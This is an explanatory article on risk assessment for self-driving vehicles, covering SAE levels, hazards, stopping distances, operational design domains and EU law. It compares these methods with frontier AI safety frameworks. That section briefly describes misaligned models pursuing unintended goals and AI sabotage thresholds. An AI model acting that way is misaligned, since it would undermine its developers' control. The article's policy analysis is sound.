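# Risk assessment for AI systems that drive vehicles

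## What a driving system does and how its risk is described

Risk assessment for automated vehicles determines how a self-driving vehicle could hurt people, how often and how badly, and whether society should accept the risk that remains after engineers have reduced it as far as they can. It covers the automated driving system (ADS), which is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision while it is engaged. The manufacturer does most of the assessment because it holds the design documents and test data, and regulators and independent researchers check parts of it. The methods come largely from older automotive safety engineering, in which engineers could assume that a human driver would correct the machine. Much of the difficulty comes from the absence of that driver.

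At the end of 2026 the largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists 14 cities as of September, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added that territory within a week in late October. The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a press report of that plan, based on unnamed sources. Among Waymo's competitors, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis in Chinese cities by 2025,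 and Aurora had begun driverless freight runs in Texas.

### The driving task

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited by its number, J3016, the dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six subtasks:

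- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
- carrying out that response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals.

The dynamic driving task does not include choosing a destination or deciding whether to travel. Other organizations also use SAE's wording. For example, FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, lists the same six subtasks.

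*Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, adds the prediction of other road users' actions to the driving task. This is important at a pedestrian crossing, where the right speed depends on what somebody is about to do. BSI also separates work done over milliseconds, such as keeping within a lane or braking for a sudden obstacle, from work done over seconds, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic. Anyone outside the system therefore has very little time to correct an error in either kind of work.

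### The SAE levels, and who catches an error

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by who performs each part of the driving task and who takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain, or ODD). SAE calls this takeover the fallback. The discussion below omits levels 0 and 1, which leave steering, speed or both to the human.

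| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver, with partial help from the system | Human driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks or the vehicle evidently fails | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

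The term ADS covers levels 3 to 5. Level 2 is driver support, however capable it seems. Waymo's cars are level 4, and level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, as IIHS notes. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

A level describes how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how well either does its part. A level 4 vehicle may therefore drive worse than a good level 2 vehicle. The current edition of the scheme, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), comes with a note that it is not a safety standard. The manufacturer assigns the level when it designs the feature, and an observer cannot work it out by watching the car. Under SAE's scheme, a driver who stops looking at the road is still the driver. The levels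 may still acquire legal force. A discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which two members of the US Congress released in January 2026, would define an automated driving system (ADS) as levels 3, 4 and 5, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A level 2 system relies on the human driver for safety. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says that anyone who is supposed to pay attention under the system's design is still driving. People supervise badly, however. IIHS points to the monotony of the job, which wears down attention, and to drivers who trust the technology too much. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that a drive can go from uneventful to fatal within a few seconds, while a supervisor whose mind has wandered can need tens of seconds to understand the scene again. At 40 km/h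 a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds. An assessment of a level 2 system therefore has to cover the driver and any means the car has of checking that the driver is watching.

Level 3 is an awkward middle level because the human may look away but must respond when the system asks. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some carmakers have moved away from level 3. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a new supervised BMW system that costs a fraction of the company's former level 3 product.

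At level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to take over when something goes wrong. The ADS must perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. SAE gives the example of a driverless vehicle in a city centre that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Sometimes the vehicle can do no better than stop in its lane, which creates a danger of its own. SAE also permits level 4 designs that prevent a passenger from taking over, to lower the risk of a crash.

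This arrangement has a gap, because a fallback starts only when the system detects that something is wrong. The system can detect that a camera has lost power, but if every component works normally and the software has classified a pedestrian as part of a lamp post, it detects no fault and no fallback begins. An attentive level 2 driver might see the pedestrian and brake. In a level 4 vehicle, only a second sensor or an independent check inside the system can catch the error. Remote staff can advise a vehicle that has stopped and cannot work out how to proceed, but they cannot replace a driver who brakes at the last second. Evidence from supervised driving therefore applies only partly to unsupervised driving, mainly because it measures the combined performance of the system and its human supervisor.

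### One moment at a pedestrian crossing

A robotaxi is 30 metres from a pedestrian crossing and approaching it at 40 km/h. A woman is walking towards the kerb, partly hidden by a parked van.

A driving system first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which rain and fog disturb less. Makers differ over which of these sensors a car needs; Tesla relies on cameras. Perception software uses the raw signals to identify objects such as pedestrians and estimate their position and speed, with some degree of confidence. The system must also locate the vehicle itself, which many systems do by matching sensor data against a detailed map.

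Prediction software then estimates what the woman may do next. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to her waiting at the kerb and 0.3 to her stepping out. Planning software compares possible paths and speeds against both possibilities and selects a plan, in this case to slow down and be ready to stop. In the last stage, actuation, the computer's commands become brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a wrong estimate in one cycle has little effect if the next few correct it.

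Simple mechanics shows how much room there is for error. A vehicle at speed *v* that takes a time *t* to begin braking, and then slows at a constant rate *a*, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Here *v* is 11.1 metres per second. Suppose that the system takes half a second from the first sight of the woman to brake pressure, and brakes firmly at 4 m/s². The robotaxi then stops in about 21 metres, with 9 to spare. Now suppose that perception misses her for two seconds longer. By the time the brakes bite, the car is about 2 metres from the crossing. Even emergency braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, would leave it travelling at about 34 km/h when it got there. These figures are only an illustration, but they explain why an assessor asks how long a perception error lasts as well as how often one occurs.

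### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action designs

The sequence above describes a modular system, in which separate pieces of software perform perception, prediction and planning, each passing its results to the next. Engineers can test each piece alone, for instance by counting how many pedestrians the perception software misses, and after a crash they can look for the stage that went wrong. However, each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so if the perception software outputs only "pedestrian, standing", the planning software cannot use the fact that the pedestrian was glancing over her shoulder at the traffic.

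An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one learned model, which takes in sensor data and puts out a path or driving commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. S&P Global Mobility names Tesla as an early mover, with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, FSD. Such a model can use cues that nobody thought to write into an interface, but it need not contain any readable statement that a pedestrian is present, so testers have to rely more on its outward behaviour. (The ways in which learned models go wrong need a discussion of their own.)

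Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model already trained on large amounts of text and images and training it further to produce driving actions, sometimes along with a written account of the scene. They hope its general knowledge will help in rare situations, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. However, large models take time to run, so a vehicle approaching a crossing travels further before it reacts. A written explanation from the model also does not prove what caused its action.

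In practice, the categories overlap. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that TIER IV, a developer of open-source driving software, has chosen a hybrid design for the next version of its Autoware system. The functions remain a useful checklist for an assessor because a vehicle with any architecture has to notice the woman, allow for what she may do, and brake in time.

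### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In this field it is usually a behaviour of the vehicle. At the crossing, the obvious hazard is that the robotaxi fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the harm is the injury or death that may follow. Hazards often occur without causing harm. If the car fails to brake and the woman jumps back in time, an assessor should still count the hazard.

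The robotaxi can also create a hazard by braking hard for a pedestrian who does not exist, because the car behind may run into it. A developer therefore cannot make the crossing safe just by making the system quicker to brake. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through this kind of false braking for automatic emergency brakes, following an example in the standard ISO 21448. Either hazard can come from a malfunction, which functional safety covers, or from a system that works as its engineers built it but is not good enough for the situation, which engineers call a problem of "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

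Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For the failure to brake, the likelihood is how often the robotaxi meets a pedestrian at a crossing, times the chance that it fails to brake, times the chance that the failure ends in a collision. Severity depends heavily on speed at impact. Betschinske and colleagues separate the risk in a single scene, which they call microscopic, from the average risk that a technology poses to society, which they call macroscopic. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis meets 100 pedestrians at crossings every day and fails to brake in one encounter in ten million, the risk in any one encounter is tiny, but the fleet has a failure every 25 days on average. With 20,000 cars, each no more likely to fail, there would be one every five days.

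Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Suppose the developer adds a second type of sensor and limits the robotaxi to 30 km/h near crossings. Under the earlier assumptions, the stopping distance falls from 21 metres to 13, so collisions become rarer and milder. Someone who runs out from behind the van 5 metres ahead of the car will still be hit. That possibility is part of the residual risk, and no realistic set of measures removes it entirely while the car keeps moving.

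Automotive standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable by society's current standards. By this definition, a safe robotaxi may still injure someone. The same test appears in the first global rules for automated driving systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Engineers can estimate how often the robotaxi will fail at the crossing. Deciding whether one failure in ten million encounters is reasonable takes a judgement about values, which depends on what the failures do to people and how human drivers behave at the same crossings.

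The assessment starts with choosing the risk categories and defining where and when the vehicle may drive. The assessor then finds and rates the hazards and sets an acceptable level of residual risk. Next, engineers test the system in situations they know to be dangerous and run further tests to find ones they have not thought of. The developer assembles the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and others review it. After release, the operator checks the estimates against what happens on the road. The activities in ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues summarise them, follow much the same order, but if the risk proves too high, the engineers change the system or restrict its use and start the analysis again.

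## Risk categories for driving systems and for language models

An assessment starts with risk categories because they determine what the assessor looks for. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sort the most serious risks by what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. Makers of driving systems sort risks by what could cause a crash. Neither scheme translates easily into the other, because dangerous-capability thresholds don't apply to robotaxis, nor crash rates to chatbots.

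### Capability thresholds for language models

The leading developers of language models set out their risk categories in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards. The frameworks began as voluntary. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on them, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

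OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and it also requires them during the development of a Critical model.

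OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk is net new if nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI.

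Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that can help people with basic training produce known weapons, and the other covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to produce new ones. A third threshold concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The last concerns automated research, and Anthropic would consider it reached if its models could replace its whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason.

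Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sorts risks into two categories, one for misuse and one for machine-learning research and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company uses critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The company has also added "tracked" levels, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* as tiers below its red lines.

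The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Code and a California law. The framework's severity threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

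| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Included, with nuclear and radiological | Included, with nuclear and radiological |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Tracked | Included | Included |
| Loss of control, misalignment | Threshold for sabotage | Under research | Included | Included |
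| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Not tracked | Included | Included |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Included | No separate category |

Developers find manipulation the hardest category to fit into this scheme. OpenAI's governance framework defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better for manipulation than testing a model beforehand.

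Developers have already reported meeting some of the thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic stated in a filing of November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A driving assessment is tied much more closely to a particular product. It covers a vehicle with a given set of sensors and a given software version, and does not include forecasts about next year's version.

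Anthropic also separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI recounts that earlier versions of the policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. By contrast, a carmaker that needs official approval to sell a vehicle cannot get it by arguing that its competitors' vehicles are less safe.

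### Causes of a crash

For driving systems, the usual categories name the ways in which a crash can come about. At the pedestrian crossing described earlier, the robotaxi might hit the woman for any of these reasons:

- **Malfunction.** A camera fails, or a software bug delays the braking command. This is the territory of functional safety and the standard ISO 26262.
- **Insufficient performance.** The perception software takes the woman for part of a lamp post. This is a SOTIF problem, which ISO 21448 covers.
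- **Misuse.** The driver of a level 2 car has fallen asleep, or a passenger in a robotaxi interferes with the controls. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.
- **Cyberattack.** An intruder alters the software or feeds it false data. Engineers use a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for vehicle cybersecurity.
- **Operational error.** A technician has left a sensor out of alignment, the operator has not updated the map, or a remote adviser has told the vehicle to proceed when it should have waited.

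A crash can have several causes, so it may fall into more than one category. The categories are meant to ensure that somebody looks for each kind of cause, because each takes different work to find. To find malfunctions, engineers go through the components and ask what happens when each one fails. This would never reveal the lamp-post error, because nothing failed, so to find that kind of error they have to search through driving situations.

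*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, a distinction that matters for both driving systems and language models. Hardware often fails at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. A worn-out camera affects one car, while a flaw in the perception software is present in every car in the fleet. Learned models make the problem worse because their design determines how they learn but not what they will learn.

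Whatever the cause, assessors express the risk as harm per mile or per hour. NHTSA estimates that about 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, those miles take 4 million hours, so the rate is about 3 deaths per 10 million hours. At 60 miles per hour, the same rate per mile becomes about 7 deaths per 10 million hours. Engineers usually state hardware failure rates per hour, so an assessor needs to know the vehicle's average speed to compare them with crash rates per mile.

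### The two schemes compared

| | Driving systems | Language models under frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A vehicle design with its software, in a stated operational design domain | A model, across everything that people may do with it |
| Source of harm | The vehicle's own movement | Mostly people who use the model's output, and increasingly the model's own actions through software |
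| Role of malicious users | One possible cause among several | Central for weapons and cyber offence, secondary for loss of control |
| Severity range | From a bruise to several deaths in a crash, and more if a fault affects a whole fleet | From about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to global catastrophe |
| Base rate | Human crashes per mile | Mostly none |
| Exposed without consent | Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles nearby | Potentially anyone, anywhere |

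Most of these differences arise because a driving system's decisions move a vehicle directly, without a person having to act on them first. A wrong decision causes harm within seconds and at a known place, so the harm is comparatively easy to count and trace. A chatbot's answer usually harms someone only after a person has read it, believed it and acted on it. That person may catch the error, but may also intend the harm. Language models that work as agents, running programs and using accounts on a user's behalf, are closer to driving systems in this respect. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, such as theft or assault.

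Older engineering methods also don't handle malicious users well. Khlaaf distinguishes safety engineering, which protects the world from a system, from security engineering, which protects the system from outside threats. A thief who breaks into a car's software is an ordinary security problem, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has not broken into anything, and the victims are outside the system. Khlaaf therefore argues that methods for scoring security vulnerabilities are a poor way to assess the harm a model may do to others, and that analysts should treat malicious use as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment.

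The missing base rate is harder to get around. It is partly a result of how developers choose their categories: if OpenAI tracks only harms that are net new, there will be little history to compare them with. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. (Cyber offence is a partial exception, since attacks are common and the High threshold is about making more of them possible.)

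*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of what a risk limit for a language model might look like, a chance of one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No amount of experience with the model could confirm that figure, so the developer would have to argue for it from capability tests and assumptions. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day would cover about 219 million miles a year, and at the average American death rate, between two and three people would die in its crashes each year. That is far too few deaths to judge the fleet's safety quickly, but the evidence would accumulate over time.

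Severity is less clear-cut than the table may suggest. A single car crash would rarely reach even the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. But if an attacker or a faulty update disabled the brakes of several thousand cars in the same hour, more than 50 people could easily die. Assessors of driving systems who consider only one vehicle at a time will miss this risk, and they could learn from those who assess language models.

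Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians have not consented to the risk it poses to them. They can at least see the car, and their city may have had some say in whether it drives there. A language model could help someone start an epidemic that kills people in a country where nobody uses the model.

### The same misreading in a chat and in a car

Suppose roadworks have lowered the speed limit on a street to 30 km/h, and mud covers part of the temporary sign. A man uploads a photo of the sign to a chatbot, asks what the limit is and gets the answer 80 km/h.

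An assessor applying a frontier safety framework has little to assess in this answer. Misreading a sign is a lack of capability, and the framework has no threshold for that. The likely harm is far below the severity threshold, and it is not net new, because people already misread signs all the time. The error is an ordinary product quality problem, which the developer might record in a test of how well the model reads images. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on facts the developer does not have: whether the man is about to drive, whether he believes the answer, and whether he notices other drivers slowing down for the roadworks.

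If a robotaxi makes the same mistake, its planning software takes 80 as the limit and speeds up. Under the assumptions used earlier for the crossing, the car's stopping distance grows from 13 metres to about 73. The assessor starts with the hazard, driving far too fast past roadworks, and works backwards to its possible causes. A faulty camera would be a malfunction. If the camera worked but the software could not cope with mud, the cause is insufficient performance. Someone may also have altered the sign on purpose, which would be an attack, or the operator may have failed to enter the roadworks into the map. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a good developer will want more than one.

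The assessor can also put numbers on it, at least in outline. The following figures are invented:

1. The 4,000 cars each pass 25 temporary speed signs a day and misread one in 100,000. That makes one misreading a day.
2. A check against the map and the speed of other traffic catches nine out of ten, leaving one every ten days.
3. One in 500 of those leads to an injury, which means one injury in 5,000 days, or about 14 years.

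At 150 miles per car per day, this cause produces one injury every 3 billion miles. The assessor can add this rate to those for other causes and compare the total with the human benchmark. But the systematic failure that Khlaaf describes weakens this estimate, because misreadings will not be spread evenly over the fleet. If the software misreads the muddy sign, every robotaxi that passes it that morning will speed up.

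No comparable calculation exists for the chatbot, even if its error rate is the same. The developer could count how often users upload photographs of road signs, but it would also need to know what those users did next.

### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

European law also separates the two kinds of system. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. A driving system also seems at first to fall under the Act, because Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and that an outside body must assess. High-risk systems normally have to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

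Annex I has two sections, however, and motor vehicles are in Section B, together with aircraft, railways, ships' equipment and tractors. Under Article 2(2), hardly any of the Act applies to high-risk systems in Section B products. What remains is the classification rule itself, Articles 102 to 109, which amend the older product laws, and Article 112, on reviews of the Act. (A provision on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, applies only under certain conditions.)

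Articles 107 and 109 amend the two main vehicle regulations, on type approval and on general vehicle safety. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components under these regulations, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The requirements can therefore apply to a robotaxi only through type approval, the procedure in which a national authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. This spares manufacturers two parallel assessments of the same car. However, the Act's requirements do not bind manufacturers directly, and their effect depends largely on how thoroughly the Commission carries them over into the vehicle rules.

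The exemption does not cover every AI system in a car. A dashboard voice assistant that plays music and answers questions is not a safety component, so the Act's ordinary rules still apply to it, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Article 2(2) also refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. If a carmaker builds its driving software on a large general-purpose model, the developer of that model would, on this wording, keep its own duties under the Act.

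In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly delay the high-risk requirements. The proposal would add a rule on real-world testing for Section B products, but vehicles would stay under type approval. Anyone relying on the exemption should check the current consolidated text.

### Borrowing safety engineering for language models

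Several researchers think that developers of language models should work more as vehicle engineers do. Khlaaf makes the most direct proposal: give general AI systems an operational design domain, meaning a defined set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Vehicle assessors accept that a vehicle that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that developers of language models have instead tried to evaluate the system in general, which is intractable because it has so many possible uses. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a generic aircraft for every purpose.

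Khlaaf's version of the domain describes the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect and the assets at stake. An assessor would go through these for each intended use and rate every hazard by likelihood and severity. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters could do this, listing hazards such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy and deciding who checks for them.

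Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the research on safety arguments for language models for concentrating on the moment of release, when the developer tests the finished model and finds nothing bad enough to stop the release. Aircraft engineers can point to decisions throughout the design that made a crash less likely, rather than relying on the fact that their test planes stayed in the air. For a language model, this would mean recording why the developer left certain data in the training set, which hazard that created, how the developer responded and what risk remained. Feakins and colleagues also see a possible counterpart to capability levels in safety integrity levels, which specify how reliable a protective function has to be. Integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas each AI developer defines its own capability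 levels. Google DeepMind already uses some of the vocabulary of safety engineering in its process, which runs from identifying risks to assessing residual risk and deciding whether to accept it.

The main objection is that these methods can't handle open-ended use. A hazard analysis starts from what the system is for, but people use a general chatbot for whatever they want, and nobody can list those purposes, let alone say how often each occurs. Some users will also look for uses the list omits, and will change their approach when a safeguard stops them. Khlaaf concedes part of the point, leaving the likelihood of each hazard to future research. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer, and they see a further problem with multiplying probability by severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity is in effect infinite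 and outweighs every other risk. They propose using the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, under which developers add safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. It is hard to see what cost would be grossly disproportionate to preventing a catastrophe of that size.

Buhl and colleagues try to answer the objection differently. They accept widespread, open-ended use as the operating context and argue from the model's limits. If a model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon even when experts try to make it do so, the assessment doesn't need to list the people who might ask for that help. The argument is good, but it works only while a model lacks the dangerous capability, and Astra has such a capability in cybersecurity. The developer then has to show that its safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them, and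 Anthropic itself declines to guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

The objection is therefore strong against applying crash-rate arithmetic to a general chatbot, but much weaker against the other practices. A developer can log hazards, name the person who accepts a residual risk and reassess after each change without foreseeing every use. Driving is also less closed than the objection assumes, because roads are full of things that no engineer has listed. Its real advantage is that the developer can enforce a boundary. An operator can program a robotaxi to stay inside its mapped area and to stop when the fog gets too thick. A language-model developer can forbid a use in its terms of service, but to enforce that rule it has to recognise the use from the words of someone who may be hiding it.

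## Defining where and when the vehicle may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated driving system may drive, and it is the enforceable limit on a robotaxi operator. The manufacturer defines the ODD before looking for hazards, because the hazards depend on those conditions. The manufacturer is also claiming that its system drives safely in every condition the ODD lists, such as moderate rain, and has to support that claim with evidence in the rest of the assessment.

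### What goes into a domain

The international standards body ISO (2023) sets out the usual structure in its standard 34503. Much of the content comes from PAS 1883, a British specification that Khastgir (2020) describes in full in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI has since withdrawn that edition of the specification, and its *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard. Both documents sort the conditions, called attributes, into three groups.

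| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Zones, road types, lanes, signs, road surface, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Rain, wind, fog, smoke, glare, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic and the vehicle itself | Traffic density, types of road user, emergency vehicles, the vehicle's own speed |

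Parked cars count as dynamic elements, since they may move off, and traffic lights count as scenery.

Khastgir gives units for many of the attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. A rain limit also needs a stated averaging period and area, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Road flooding, which happens when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, is a separate attribute from standing water, which collects in a dip.

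ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will work. If a city floods, for example, flooding is part of the target operational domain even if the ODD excludes it. ISO accepts that in practice no written ODD will cover everything that happens there, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

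### A sample domain for an urban robotaxi

The limits below are invented, but they have the form that an assessor should expect.

| Attribute | Limit | How the vehicle or operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A mapped zone of 60 km² | Position and map |
| Road type | City streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h; no motorways, slip roads or tunnels | Map |
| Vehicle speed | At most 50 km/h | Wheel sensors |
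| Rain | At most 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the vehicle | Rain sensor, weather radar |
| Fog | Visibility of at least 200 m | Lidar range, weather stations |
| Light | Day or night, with at least 5 lux on the road | Light sensor, map of street lamps |
| Surface | Dry or wet; no ice, no snow, no water across the full width of a lane | Cameras, lidar, thermometer, flood alerts |
| Traffic | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and animals | Perception software |

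*Extra rule: when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h, the vehicle drives at no more than 40 km/h.*

The extra rule is there because a table cannot easily show how one condition depends on another, a weakness that Khastgir also points out. The rule comes from the stopping-distance formula used earlier. With half a second of delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h stops in about 31 metres on a dry road. If a wet road cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs about 39 metres. Slowing to 40 km/h on the wet road reduces that to about 26 metres, which is less than the dry-road distance at 50 km/h.

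Someone also has to decide how to treat conditions that the table leaves out. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which permits only what it lists, from a permissive one, which permits everything except what it excludes. An example in PAS 1883, from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, shows why the choice matters. Its checklist rules out flooded surfaces and allows standing water in "small depths only". A second version of the same domain, written as sentences, allows standing water without mentioning depth or flooding. This version excludes floods only if it is read restrictively, and it loses the depth limit under either reading. The sample above is restrictive, so it has to mention animals, or a dog on the pavement would put the car outside its domain.

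A narrow domain is easier to justify because there are fewer conditions to test, but the vehicle will leave it more often. Suppose the rain limit is 7.6 mm/h, and rain exceeds it on 30 days a year, with 200 cars on the road each time. That makes 6,000 exits a year, 200 at a time. Raising the limit to 50 mm/h, which rain exceeds on one day a year, would reduce this to 200 exits, but the manufacturer would then have to show that the cameras, lidar and brakes cope with heavy rain. Each exit carries its own risk, so an assessor should ask for the expected number of exits along with the limits.

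The right-hand column of the table is as important as the limits, because neither the vehicle nor its operator can enforce a limit on something they cannot measure. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements, so the assessor has to check that each attribute can be measured. The London trial's depth limit, for example, is hard to enforce because cameras and lidar can show that water covers a street but do not reliably show how deep it is. The sample therefore uses a visible condition, water across the full width of a lane, although this will sometimes stop the car at a harmless film of water.

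### Monitoring, exits and responses

While the vehicle drives, the ADS or its operator has to keep comparing the conditions around it with the ODD. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, treat exits as inevitable on open roads and break a safe exit into claims that a manufacturer must support. In the order in which things happen, the work goes like this:

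1. **Measure each attribute.** Road type comes from the map, and rain from a sensor or a weather service. Some attributes need interpretation. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) applies vision-language models, which process both images and text, to recognising ISO 34503 attributes in camera pictures.
2. **Compare the measurements with the limits.** The software must decide whether the vehicle is inside the domain, outside it or about to leave.
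3. **Respond.** The vehicle can slow down, take another route, end the trip early or carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. Remote staff may help it to choose.
4. **Check that the response worked.** Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system misses heavy snow and how often a manoeuvre, once started, ends in a safe stop.

An error at any step can make the other steps ineffective. In Loba and colleagues' example, an automated truck may use motorways but not in heavy snow. If its sensors underestimate the snow, the software does not detect that the truck has left its ODD and starts no manoeuvre, so the truck keeps driving in conditions its designers ruled out. A learned detector for unusual conditions does not solve this problem. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves such detectors out of its method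 because each would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

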